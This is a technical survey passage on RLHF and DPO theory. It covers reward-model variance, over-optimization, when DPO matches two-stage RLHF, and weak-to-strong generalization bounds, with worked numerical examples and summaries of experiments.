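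Gradient ascent still reaches the maximum from any starting point here, but it can be slow. Around θ = −10, starting one unit lower makes it take about 2.6 times as long. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for tabular policies using a PL condition. With the usual softmax and KL penalty, the constant in that condition can be exponentially small in the problem's parameters. Changing both the softmax function and the penalty gives much better constants. These tabular guarantees don't apply to deep networks, because different responses share weights.

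### Accurate reward models that train slowly

In the two-response example, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward across the policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the gradient is small when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the initial policy. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound 10 times larger.

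The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores in a pair are. Razin and colleagues prove for tabular policies that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training against one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a very high score to one good response.

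They tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a high-quality reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They built another by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranks responses. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained policies three times on each reward, for up to six passes through the prompts.

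| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, only the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, only other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models. In the first two passes, one learned model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the increase in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

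The comparison included only a handful of reward models, one designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not be typical. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and could then fall.

### Small average error, large regret

A reward model with a very small average error can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One in 10,000 responses from the reference policy is of a different kind, with a true reward of 0, which the model scores as 2. The average error is only 0.0002, but a policy that maximizes the score produces just the second kind, so its true reward is 0.

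A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The policy that exactly solves the penalized objective gives the rare kind of response 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and 69% of the time at β = 0.1. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in general, low expected error on the training distribution does not ensure low regret.

Either of two stronger conditions would be enough. If the reward model's error is at most ε on every response, the policy that maximizes its score loses at most 2ε. If the error averages ε over the data, and neither the trained policy nor the best policy makes any response more than c times as likely as it is in the data, the loss is at most 2cε. In the example, c is 10,000, which makes this bound useless. Both conditions concern the responses the policy will produce after training, so a test on the original data cannot establish them.

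### Over-optimization in trained models

*Over-optimization* occurs when training raises the learned reward without a matching rise in true quality. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the classic pattern, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

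The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies on scores from written grading criteria. In a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points.

An imperfect learned reward doesn't have to make the policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly. The harm depends on whether optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates.

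In other recent experiments, quality stopped improving but barely fell. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, yet the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They credit the KL penalty for the small drop. The drop was 0.067 in one exploratory run with β = 0.001, compared with at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05. This is suggestive but rests on single runs.

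Reward models with the same average accuracy can reward different serious mistakes. In these experiments, the Qwen and Llama reward models were both 79.8% accurate. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so far less often, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy.

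The idealized theory can still predict some of what training does. Under the exact solution to the penalized objective, a small change in the reward shifts the average of any feature, such as response length, by about 1/β times the feature's covariance with the reward change, taken over responses to the same prompt. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this covariance to forecast how a 1.7-billion-parameter policy would change before training it. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they had a consistent sign, and explained 82% of the shift in formatting and length after 200 steps.

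The theory was much less accurate about how far the policy would move. With β = 0.005, the exact solution implies a multiplier of 200 on the covariance, but the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49. Longer training didn't close the gap. In runs of 400 steps, raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 should have cut the final response to a quarter, but the response fell only from 7.4 to 3.9.

Forecasts of quality also held only briefly for six deliberately altered reward models, ranked by how much unearned reward they produced. The correlation between the predicted and observed rankings was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30 but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. For three reward models that were genuine upgrades, the predicted ranking held to step 200.

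## When direct preference optimization matches two-stage RLHF

DPO gives the same policy as two-stage RLHF if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. This result also assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, DPO can produce a policy with a lower expected reward than the model it started from.

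### From the penalized objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all responses y. The DPO loss follows in five steps:

1. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).
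2. Choose π = π*. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so this choice is optimal. **This is the step that needs every probability distribution to be available**, because π* could be any distribution with the same support as π_ref.
3. Solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels, and the chance that y₁ beats y₂ is σ(β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).
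5. Replace the unknown π* with the trainable policy π_θ, and choose the weights θ that make the observed choices most probable.

The quantity β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's **implicit reward**. With β = 0.1, doubling a response's probability raises its implicit reward by about 0.07.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward, and remark that even deriving the DPO loss requires this. DPO still matches RLHF under the weaker assumption that the class contains π*, the optimal policy for the true reward. In that case π* predicts every win rate correctly, so no other policy can fit unlimited data better.

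Step 2 can fail even when the DPO loss is convex. A log-linear policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(θ·φ(y)), where the features φ are fixed, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its DPO loss is convex in the weights θ, but the policy class may still not contain π*.

### A projection that depends on the comparisons

When the class lacks π*, DPO has to compromise between pairs. Gopalan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, it chooses the implicit reward that minimizes

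Σ n(y, y′)·KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared y with y′. This is White's theorem with the comparison counts as weights. If some implicit reward gets every win probability right, all the terms are zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, pairs that people compared often get a close fit at the expense of the rest.

Shi and colleagues show that, with a correct reward model, the gradient of RLHF's second stage equals the gradient of the squared error in the implicit reward gaps, averaged over pairs that the current policy produces. DPO uses a logistic loss averaged over the pairs in the data set. Both losses are minimized at π*, but in a policy class without π* they usually have different minimizers.

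In a deep network, the implicit rewards generally form a curved set, so DPO's projection may not be unique either.

### Three responses and one weight

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes the policy worse. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight t and gives them probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, respectively. It starts at t = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1.

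Raising t makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. The implicit reward of response 1 is βt higher than that of response 3 and 2βt higher than that of response 2. The true differences are 1 and −1, so no value of t matches both.

Let β = 2. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO sets 2t = 1, so t = 0.5. The probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 33% to 19%, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. If people compare only responses 1 and 2, DPO sets 4t = −1, so t = −0.25, and the expected reward rises.

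| Comparisons | t | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Only 1 against 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.722 |
| Only 1 against 2 | −0.25 | 1.09 | 1.052 |
| Only 2 against 3 | −1.00 | 1.42 | 0.888 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.048 |
| Best penalized policy in the class | −0.33 | 1.13 | 1.055 |

Comparing only responses 2 and 3 gives the highest expected reward in the table, but the policy moves so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

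RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the expected reward here. The KL penalty is zero for the starting policy, so any policy that scores at least as well as the starting policy on the penalized objective must have at least as high an expected reward.

Suppose 98% of an unlimited data set compares responses 1 and 3, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. A reward model with a separate number for each response would learn all three rewards, but DPO would still end at t ≈ 0.45, with an expected reward of 0.89. The test is fair to DPO only if the data include the other pairs, because a reward model could not learn the reward of response 2 from comparisons of responses 1 and 3 alone.

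The failure requires unbalanced data. DPO moves in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. Drawing both responses from the uniform starting policy would make all three pairs equally common.

The example isolates the effect of realizability. The DPO loss is convex in t, the implicit rewards form a straight line if constants are ignored, and Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimization. The starting policy covers every response well, since no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the starting policy does.

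### Which method wins when a class is too small

Shi and colleagues compare the methods on the penalized objective under the true reward, again assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. The result depends on whether the reward class or the policy class is too small.

| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good and can be strictly better |
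| **Reward class lacks it** | DPO is at least as good and can be strictly better | Equal if both classes express the same reward gaps; otherwise either can win |

Their example of an RLHF advantage can be built with the same one-weight policy, using true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and comparing all pairs equally often. Responses 1 and 2 tie, so DPO stays at t = 0 for any β, and response 3 still has a probability of 1/3 despite its reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the policies with the highest penalized value have t near 10 or −10 and almost always give one of the two good responses. That value is about 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

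Gopalan and colleagues point out that this example relies on symmetric rewards and that the DPO policy stays where it started, whereas in their own example it gets worse. RLHF's advantage also depends on the optimizer. The penalized objective has zero gradient at t = 0, so gradient ascent that starts exactly there never moves, although a little noise would move it away.

Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. If the policy can be any distribution but the reward model can only assign the three responses rewards of s, −s and 0, up to an additive constant, training sets s to 0, so all three get the same reward. RLHF then returns the starting policy, while DPO finds the optimum.

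If the reward model has the same restriction as the policy, RLHF produces the same error as DPO. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model with this restriction would learn rewards of 1, −1 and 0 from comparisons of responses 1 and 3. The best policy for those rewards at β = 2 is again t = 0.5. RLHF's advantage therefore comes from using a reward model that can represent reward differences the policy cannot.

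Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too small for its task. The reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an optimal policy must account for every way a response might continue.

Suppose that after first token A, the reference model earns a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that after B it always earns 1. Both tokens have an average reward of 1. But with β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 1.54, because it can make the better continuation more likely after A. A policy network has to represent a factor like this for every partial response.

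Shi and colleagues tested all four cases by training GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts and evaluating it on 2,000, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. They used a harmlessness reward model of the same size in place of human judgement, and the DPO runs used fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. RLHF won when they froze policy layers. DPO won when they instead restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. DPO also won with both restrictions, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

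These results match the theory, but the experiments don't establish that the unrestricted networks could represent the optimal policy or the true reward. Shi and colleagues also cite studies of larger models, including the Llama and Tulu 2 families, in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward signal was good.

### How much data each method needs

Even when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO may need more comparisons than two-stage RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. In their task, the part of the reward that has to be learned depends on only k of the first token's d features. The optimal policy must also account for the second token, so it can depend on all d features.

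With n comparisons, a reward model that uses at most k of d features can reach a mean squared error in the reward gaps of order k·log(d)/n. Once n exceeds roughly d², DPO's worst-case error is at least of order d/n, whatever estimator is used. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the first rate is about 14 times smaller than the second, ignoring constants.

This separation is weaker in practice than it looks. Finding the best k features generally means searching through combinations of them. For a computationally efficient estimator, the paper's bound is of order √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than DPO's upper bound once n exceeds d². Shi and colleagues also cite a measurement in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. If a model uses 5% of 4,000 features, k·log(d) is only about 2.4 times smaller than d.

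The experiments are consistent with the theorem. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Both kinds of model had at least 85% training accuracy.

### Extra variables for what the policy cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction δ(y) to the implicit reward. The correction must satisfy

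Σ π_ref(y)·δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

with an average over prompts as well. A reward of this form gives the starting policy no reason to change its weights, so RLHF with a large β would ignore it. Together, θ and δ can fit any reward, and δ absorbs the part that should not affect the policy.

In the three-response example, the condition is δ(1) = δ(2). The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which goes into δ. At β = 2, the first part gives t = −0.25, regardless of how often people compared each pair. The best value is −0.33. The two values differ because the theory is accurate only for large β.

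In one set of experiments, Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, a data set of comparisons, then used two other benchmarks to test whether the models gave the better of two responses a higher score. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO | RewardBench 2: DPO | RewardBench 2: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
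| Llama-3.1-8B | +8.2 | +14.3 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +6.3 | +12.5 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +11.3 | +22.2 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six tests where training and test data came from the same benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO training on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO training on the same data. On law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%.

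The advantage was especially large when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block or a small adapter, as expected if misspecification caused DPO's errors. But the theorem does not fully explain the gains. It concerns policies with far fewer weights than possible responses, while the implementation has only two correction variables per comparison, far fewer than the network's weights. If the gradients for the sampled responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 meets the condition. For large models, the implementation replaces the condition with a soft penalty on each batch and keeps δ away from zero, so the benefit may come partly from another effect of the changed loss.

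### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO training sometimes lowers the probability of the preferred response, which is called **likelihood displacement**. The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss improves, even though 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses.

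Displacement is sometimes correct. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The middle response is usually preferred to the worst one, but its probability should still fall from 33% to 11% because a much better response exists.

Gradient steps can cause harmful displacement even in a policy class that contains every distribution. Take a log-linear policy with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, and three responses with features (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). These weights can produce any reward gaps between the responses. A step on a comparison that prefers the second response to the third raises only a, so the probabilities become proportional to e^(3a), e^a and 1. The first response gains the most probability, even if it is terrible, and the second immediately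 becomes less likely. With enough comparisons that involve the first response, further training would correct this by lowering b.

Misspecification is a separate cause, and a different optimizer would not help, because the exact minimizer of the loss is itself the wrong policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19%, while that of an inferior one rises from 33% to 51%. They describe this as more extreme than ordinary displacement, in which both responses become less likely but the gap between them is supposed to move in the right direction.

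### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the optimal policy also gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails, for example, when the reference policy makes the worse response ten times as likely as the better one, the true reward gap is 1 and β = 1. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the better response by e, about 2.7, so the worse response is still about 3.7 times as likely.

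The DPO derivation still works in this case. The change in odds gives an implicit reward gap of log(2.7) ≈ 1. This matches the true gap and gives the correct win rate of 73%. The substitution in step 4 is an identity whichever response the optimum favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say their condition concerns the equivalence of the objectives instead.

The argument for that version is that the DPO loss always falls as the policy favours the preferred response more strongly, so its optimum lies at infinity. This is true of a pair with a single label, but under the Bradley–Terry model the worse response wins 27% of the comparisons in the example, and each of those wins pushes the policy toward it. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of exactly 1, which is the RLHF optimum, so the claimed "if and only if" fails for the population loss.

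With finite data, training can push a flexible policy's gap between two responses towards infinity if every label for that pair agrees. This can happen whichever response the optimal policy favours, and an unregularized reward model has the same problem.

The paper does show that a policy can have low DPO loss and still prefer rejected responses. DPO measures improvement over the reference policy, and its gradient for a pair shrinks as that improvement grows, even if the policy doesn't yet favour the better response. The KL-penalized RLHF objective can have the same result, so the problem is a reason to question that objective, or to choose a better reference policy or a smaller β.

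Yang and colleagues report that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap divided by β was 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02, or a win rate of 50.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. The reference policy's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7. Some of that spread may reflect differences in response length, since each additional token lowers a response's probability.

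Constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds a bonus for favouring the preferred response. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO had a win rate of 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when the reference model was deliberately made worse by training it on rejected responses. When 20% of the data was used for this, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. This is good evidence that the bonus helps when the reference model is poor. It doesn't show whether DPO matches two-stage RLHF, because CPO has a different objective and the comparison includes no policy trained with two-stage RLHF.

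### Online data, ratings and unknown choice rules

*Online DPO* collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, repeating this until the policy stops changing gives t ≈ −0.28, much closer to the best value of −0.33 than the 0.5 that DPO learned from comparisons of responses 1 and 3. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO beats both ordinary DPO and RLHF in some cases where the two classes have the same restriction.

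Online sampling doesn't always help DPO. In an example from Shi and colleagues with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, online DPO stays at the uniform policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. That imitation gets worse as the range of rewards grows. When they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4 in their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO.

Ratings can reduce the amount of data that DPO needs, because they give the size of a large lead, which win rates barely reveal. One method from Viano and colleagues, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss the term

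(rating gap − implicit reward gap)²/(2V),

where V is the variance of the noise in the ratings. If R is the largest possible reward, their bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the square root of the smaller of e^R·R² and R² + V. For R = 5 and V = 1, these are about 3,700 and 26.

In experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, a related method, RDPO, had the highest win rate in three of the six tests, and ML-RDPO had the highest in two. Viano and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong ratings by swapping the scores in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO's performance fell quickly when the ratings had a high weight but barely changed when they had a lower one.

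Ratings do not make up for a policy class that is too small. In the three-response example, a perfect rating of response 1 against response 3 still leads to t = 0.5.

Kallus's method drops the Bradley–Terry formula and assumes only that a larger reward gap never makes the better response less likely to win. Under this assumption, the data no longer determine the scale of the rewards, so the method fixes how far the policy may move from the reference instead of β. Like using ratings, this does not change the policy class.

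The most direct way to enlarge a small policy class is to train more of the network. In Gopalan and colleagues' tests, accuracy generally rose as they trained a larger share of the layers, but the gains diminished beyond 75%.

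## When a strong model improves on its weak teacher

Training more of a network lets it represent better policies but also reproduce more of the errors in its training labels. In weak-to-strong training, all the labels come from a weaker teacher, so the student can improve on the teacher only if it leaves out some of the teacher's errors. The bound from Charikar and colleagues limits the student's error to the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is the student's error measured against the teacher's labels. Under this bound, a larger misfit guarantees a larger improvement.

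### The theorem and its proof

In their setting, each model has a representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and a small head, which computes the output from those features. They freeze the student's representation and train only its head, so the set of functions the student can learn is convex if the head is linear.

Let g be the true function, t the teacher's function and s the student's. For any three functions, expanding the squares gives

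E(t − g)² − E(s − g)² = E(s − t)² − 2·E[(t − s)(g − s)].

The left side is the gain, and the first term on the right is the misfit. The theorem amounts to the claim that the *overlap*, E[(t − s)(g − s)], is never positive. The proof repeats the argument about small steps in a convex class, with the teacher's answers as the labels:

1. A small step from the student towards the truth stays in the class, because **realizability** puts g in the class and **convexity** adds everything between s and g.
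2. By **exact minimization**, no such step can bring the student closer to the teacher. If the overlap were positive, a small enough step would do so, so the overlap is at most zero.

With only two inputs, a function is a point in the plane, and we can measure error as the sum of the squared errors on the two inputs. Suppose the student's class is the horizontal axis, the truth is (0, 0) and the teacher is (1, 1). The student is then (1, 0), the nearest point on the axis to the teacher. The teacher's error is 2, the misfit between student and teacher is 1, and the student's error is 1. The student still has the horizontal part of the teacher's error but not the vertical part, which its class cannot express.

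With a linear head, the student can move either towards or away from the truth without leaving the class, so the overlap is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

The proof assumes nothing about the teacher. With n training examples instead of unlimited data, the bound gains terms of order n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

### Breaking each assumption

Without convexity, the student can be worse than its teacher. Suppose the class contains only the numbers 0 and 3, the truth is 0 and the teacher's answer is 2. The student picks 3 because it is closer to 2 than 0 is. Its squared error is 9, compared with the teacher's 4. The squared misfit between student and teacher is 1, so if the theorem applied, the student's error would be at most 4 − 1 = 3.

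The damage can be milder in a class of neural networks. Suppose the class is c + a·ReLU(wx), a single ReLU unit with its kink fixed at 0, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The truth is 0.2 + 0.2·ReLU(x), and the teacher is |x|/2, tilted very slightly so that its left side is higher. The student then learns the mirror image of the truth. Its error is about 0.0133, lower than the teacher's 0.0167. But the misfit between student and teacher is also about 0.0167, and the gain is a fifth of that, whereas the theorem would guarantee a gain at least as large as the misfit.

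To break realizability, let the class be the horizontal axis again, but let the truth be (0, 2) and the teacher (1, 1). The student moves to (1, 0). Its error is 5, compared with the teacher's 2. For a linear head, the exact relation is

gain = misfit − 2·E[t_out · g_out],

where t_out and g_out are the parts of the teacher's function and of the truth that the head cannot express. Here that is 1 − 2 × 1 × 2 = −3. A missing truth does no harm if these two parts are unrelated. It does harm if the teacher is partly right about something that the student cannot express.

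The bound can also fail when minimization is inexact. If the truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (1, 1), poor training could leave the student at (3, 0), with a large misfit of 5 and an error of 9.

### Experiments with frozen representations

Charikar and colleagues ran synthetic experiments in which a random five-layer network supplied the true features. They pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student, froze the representations, and trained linear heads on 100 new tasks. The gain was close to the misfit both when the student had the true features and when it had learned its own imperfect ones. The first result was almost guaranteed because the heads were linear, so the second is more informative.

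They also added a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear head, which makes the class non-convex, but the gain still matched the misfit closely. One possible reason is that a smoothly curved set looks nearly flat over short distances, so the overlap stays small if the student ends up near the truth. The class containing only 0 and 3 is not smooth in this way.

When the better network taught the worse one, the misfit matched the student's *loss* in accuracy instead. Cutting the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each had the same effect without swapping the networks, since the eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one. The misfit can be measured without true labels, but it doesn't show on its own whether the student has become better or worse than its teacher.

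They then predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, using a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules as the student and eight much smaller networks as teachers. If the theorem held exactly, choosing the teacher with the smallest "teacher error minus misfit" would give the student with the best guarantee. The table shows which teacher this rule selected on each data set. The last column gives the rank correlation, over all eight teachers, between teacher error minus misfit and the student's true error, calculated from the published figures.

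| Data set | Teacher error minus misfit | True error of the selected student | Lowest true error of any student | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The student's true error exceeded the supposed upper bound in all 24 cases. In five of them the bound was negative, and a squared error can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms are not negligible here.

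The ranking is more reliable than the numerical values, but choosing the widest teacher would have worked at least as well as the ranking rule. It would have selected the same student on Lipop and ESOL and a better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. The ranking rule also requires the teacher's true error, so it cannot be used where no true labels exist.

### Classification

Squared error suits numerical predictions, but language models output probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to any *Bregman divergence*. Such a divergence comes from a strictly convex function φ, and measures how far φ(x) lies above the linear approximation to φ at y:

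D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y).

Squared error is the Bregman divergence generated by φ(x) = x², and KL divergence between probability distributions is the one generated by φ(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. Projection onto a closed convex set obeys the same kind of inequality for every Bregman divergence. If the class is convex and contains the truth, the student's cross-entropy is therefore at most the teacher's cross-entropy minus KL(student ‖ teacher).

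The student has to minimize KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas ordinary training minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student). Suppose a student must give the same probability for two equally common inputs. The true probability is 0.9 for both, but the teacher answers 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. Minimizing KL(student ‖ teacher) gives a student that answers 0.75, and its gain and misfit are both 0.112. Ordinary training gives a student that answers 0.70, and the inequality fails because its gain of 0.068 is smaller than its misfit of 0.102.

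Another obstacle is that a single logistic head does not give a convex class, because averaging two heads' scores is different from averaging their probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k heads, which makes the class closer to convex but adds an error term of order √(c/k) for c classes. Unlike the usual loss for one logistic head, the new objective is not convex in the weights, and they note that this can make it harder to minimize.

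They tested the method with 100 heads on frozen representations. GPT-2 taught larger GPT-2 models on four language data sets, and the image network AlexNet taught two stronger image networks. Larger GPT-2 students had more misfit and lower test loss, and the image results showed the same relation. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Under the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, up to the error term.

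Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to failed realizability. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they measured errors against the predictions of the best such student instead of the true labels, gain and misfit agreed more closely. That supports their explanation, but the gain now measures how far a student moves towards the best available head, and the student may not move equally far towards the true labels.

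### Dropping convexity and realizability

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither assumption. They treat the teacher as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different teacher, and average over training runs. Once the student is fixed, the overlap depends only on t̄, the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. They call t̄ the *posterior mean teacher*. For squared error, their result is

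gain ≥ misfit − 2·√(student error)·√(E(s − t̄)²).

The last term, the residual, is zero if the student matches t̄. Suppose the truth is 0, the teacher is equally likely to answer 1 or 3, and the student answers 2 in either case. The teacher's average squared error is 5, the student's squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1, so the gain equals the misfit. The student has removed the variation between teachers but kept their average error of 2. A student trained by human supervisors would likewise keep a mistake that they all make.

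If only one teacher could have led to each student, then t̄ is the teacher itself. The bound then reduces to

√(student error) ≤ √(teacher error) + √(misfit),

which is true of any three functions. In the case where the student chooses between 0 and 3, the residual is 6, and the bound allows a student error of 4 − 1 + 6 = 9, exactly what occurs. The theorem no longer assumes convexity or realizability, but it promises an improvement only when the residual is smaller than the misfit.

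That is hard to check because an ordinary training run produces one teacher and one student, so it doesn't show which other teachers would have led to the same student. The residual also contains the student's true error, which is what one wants to know. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior mean teacher generally cannot be computed, and they approximate it by averaging several teachers trained on different data. This average covers all the teachers, not only those that could have led to a particular student.

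They prove that the residual vanishes in one example, where a very large student with fixed random features learns from a linear teacher. Each teacher weight has variance B, and there are n training examples in d input dimensions, with n smaller than d. As n, d and the student's size grow with n/d fixed, the misfit and the gain both approach B(1 − n/d), which is 0.4 if B = 1 and n = 0.6d.

This example is special because the student trains only a linear head, which makes its class convex. The assumptions also make the average teacher's share of the output shrink to zero as d grows, so the teachers become almost pure noise. A student that always output 0 would gain B, which is more than the trained student gains.

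### Why a student might not copy its teacher

A larger student is more likely to be able to represent the truth, but also more likely to be able to represent its teacher exactly. If it can represent the teacher, exact minimization makes it a copy, and both the misfit and the guaranteed gain are zero. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object to the earlier theorems on these grounds in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. They argue that a student that improves because it cannot fit its teacher may just have a different bias rather than be stronger.

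Their own theory does not assume exact minimization, because they stop the student's training early. Teacher and student are both networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed units and a trained output layer, and the student has far more units. Gradient descent learns the components of the teacher's function at different speeds. After time T, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a component whose speed is λ. If the true function lies in the fast components and much of the teacher's error lies in the slow ones, stopping early filters out much of the error.

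Suppose there are two components, with speeds 1 and 0.01. The truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is (0.9, 0.3), which has an error of 0.1.

| Training time | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | −0.317 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| 500 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

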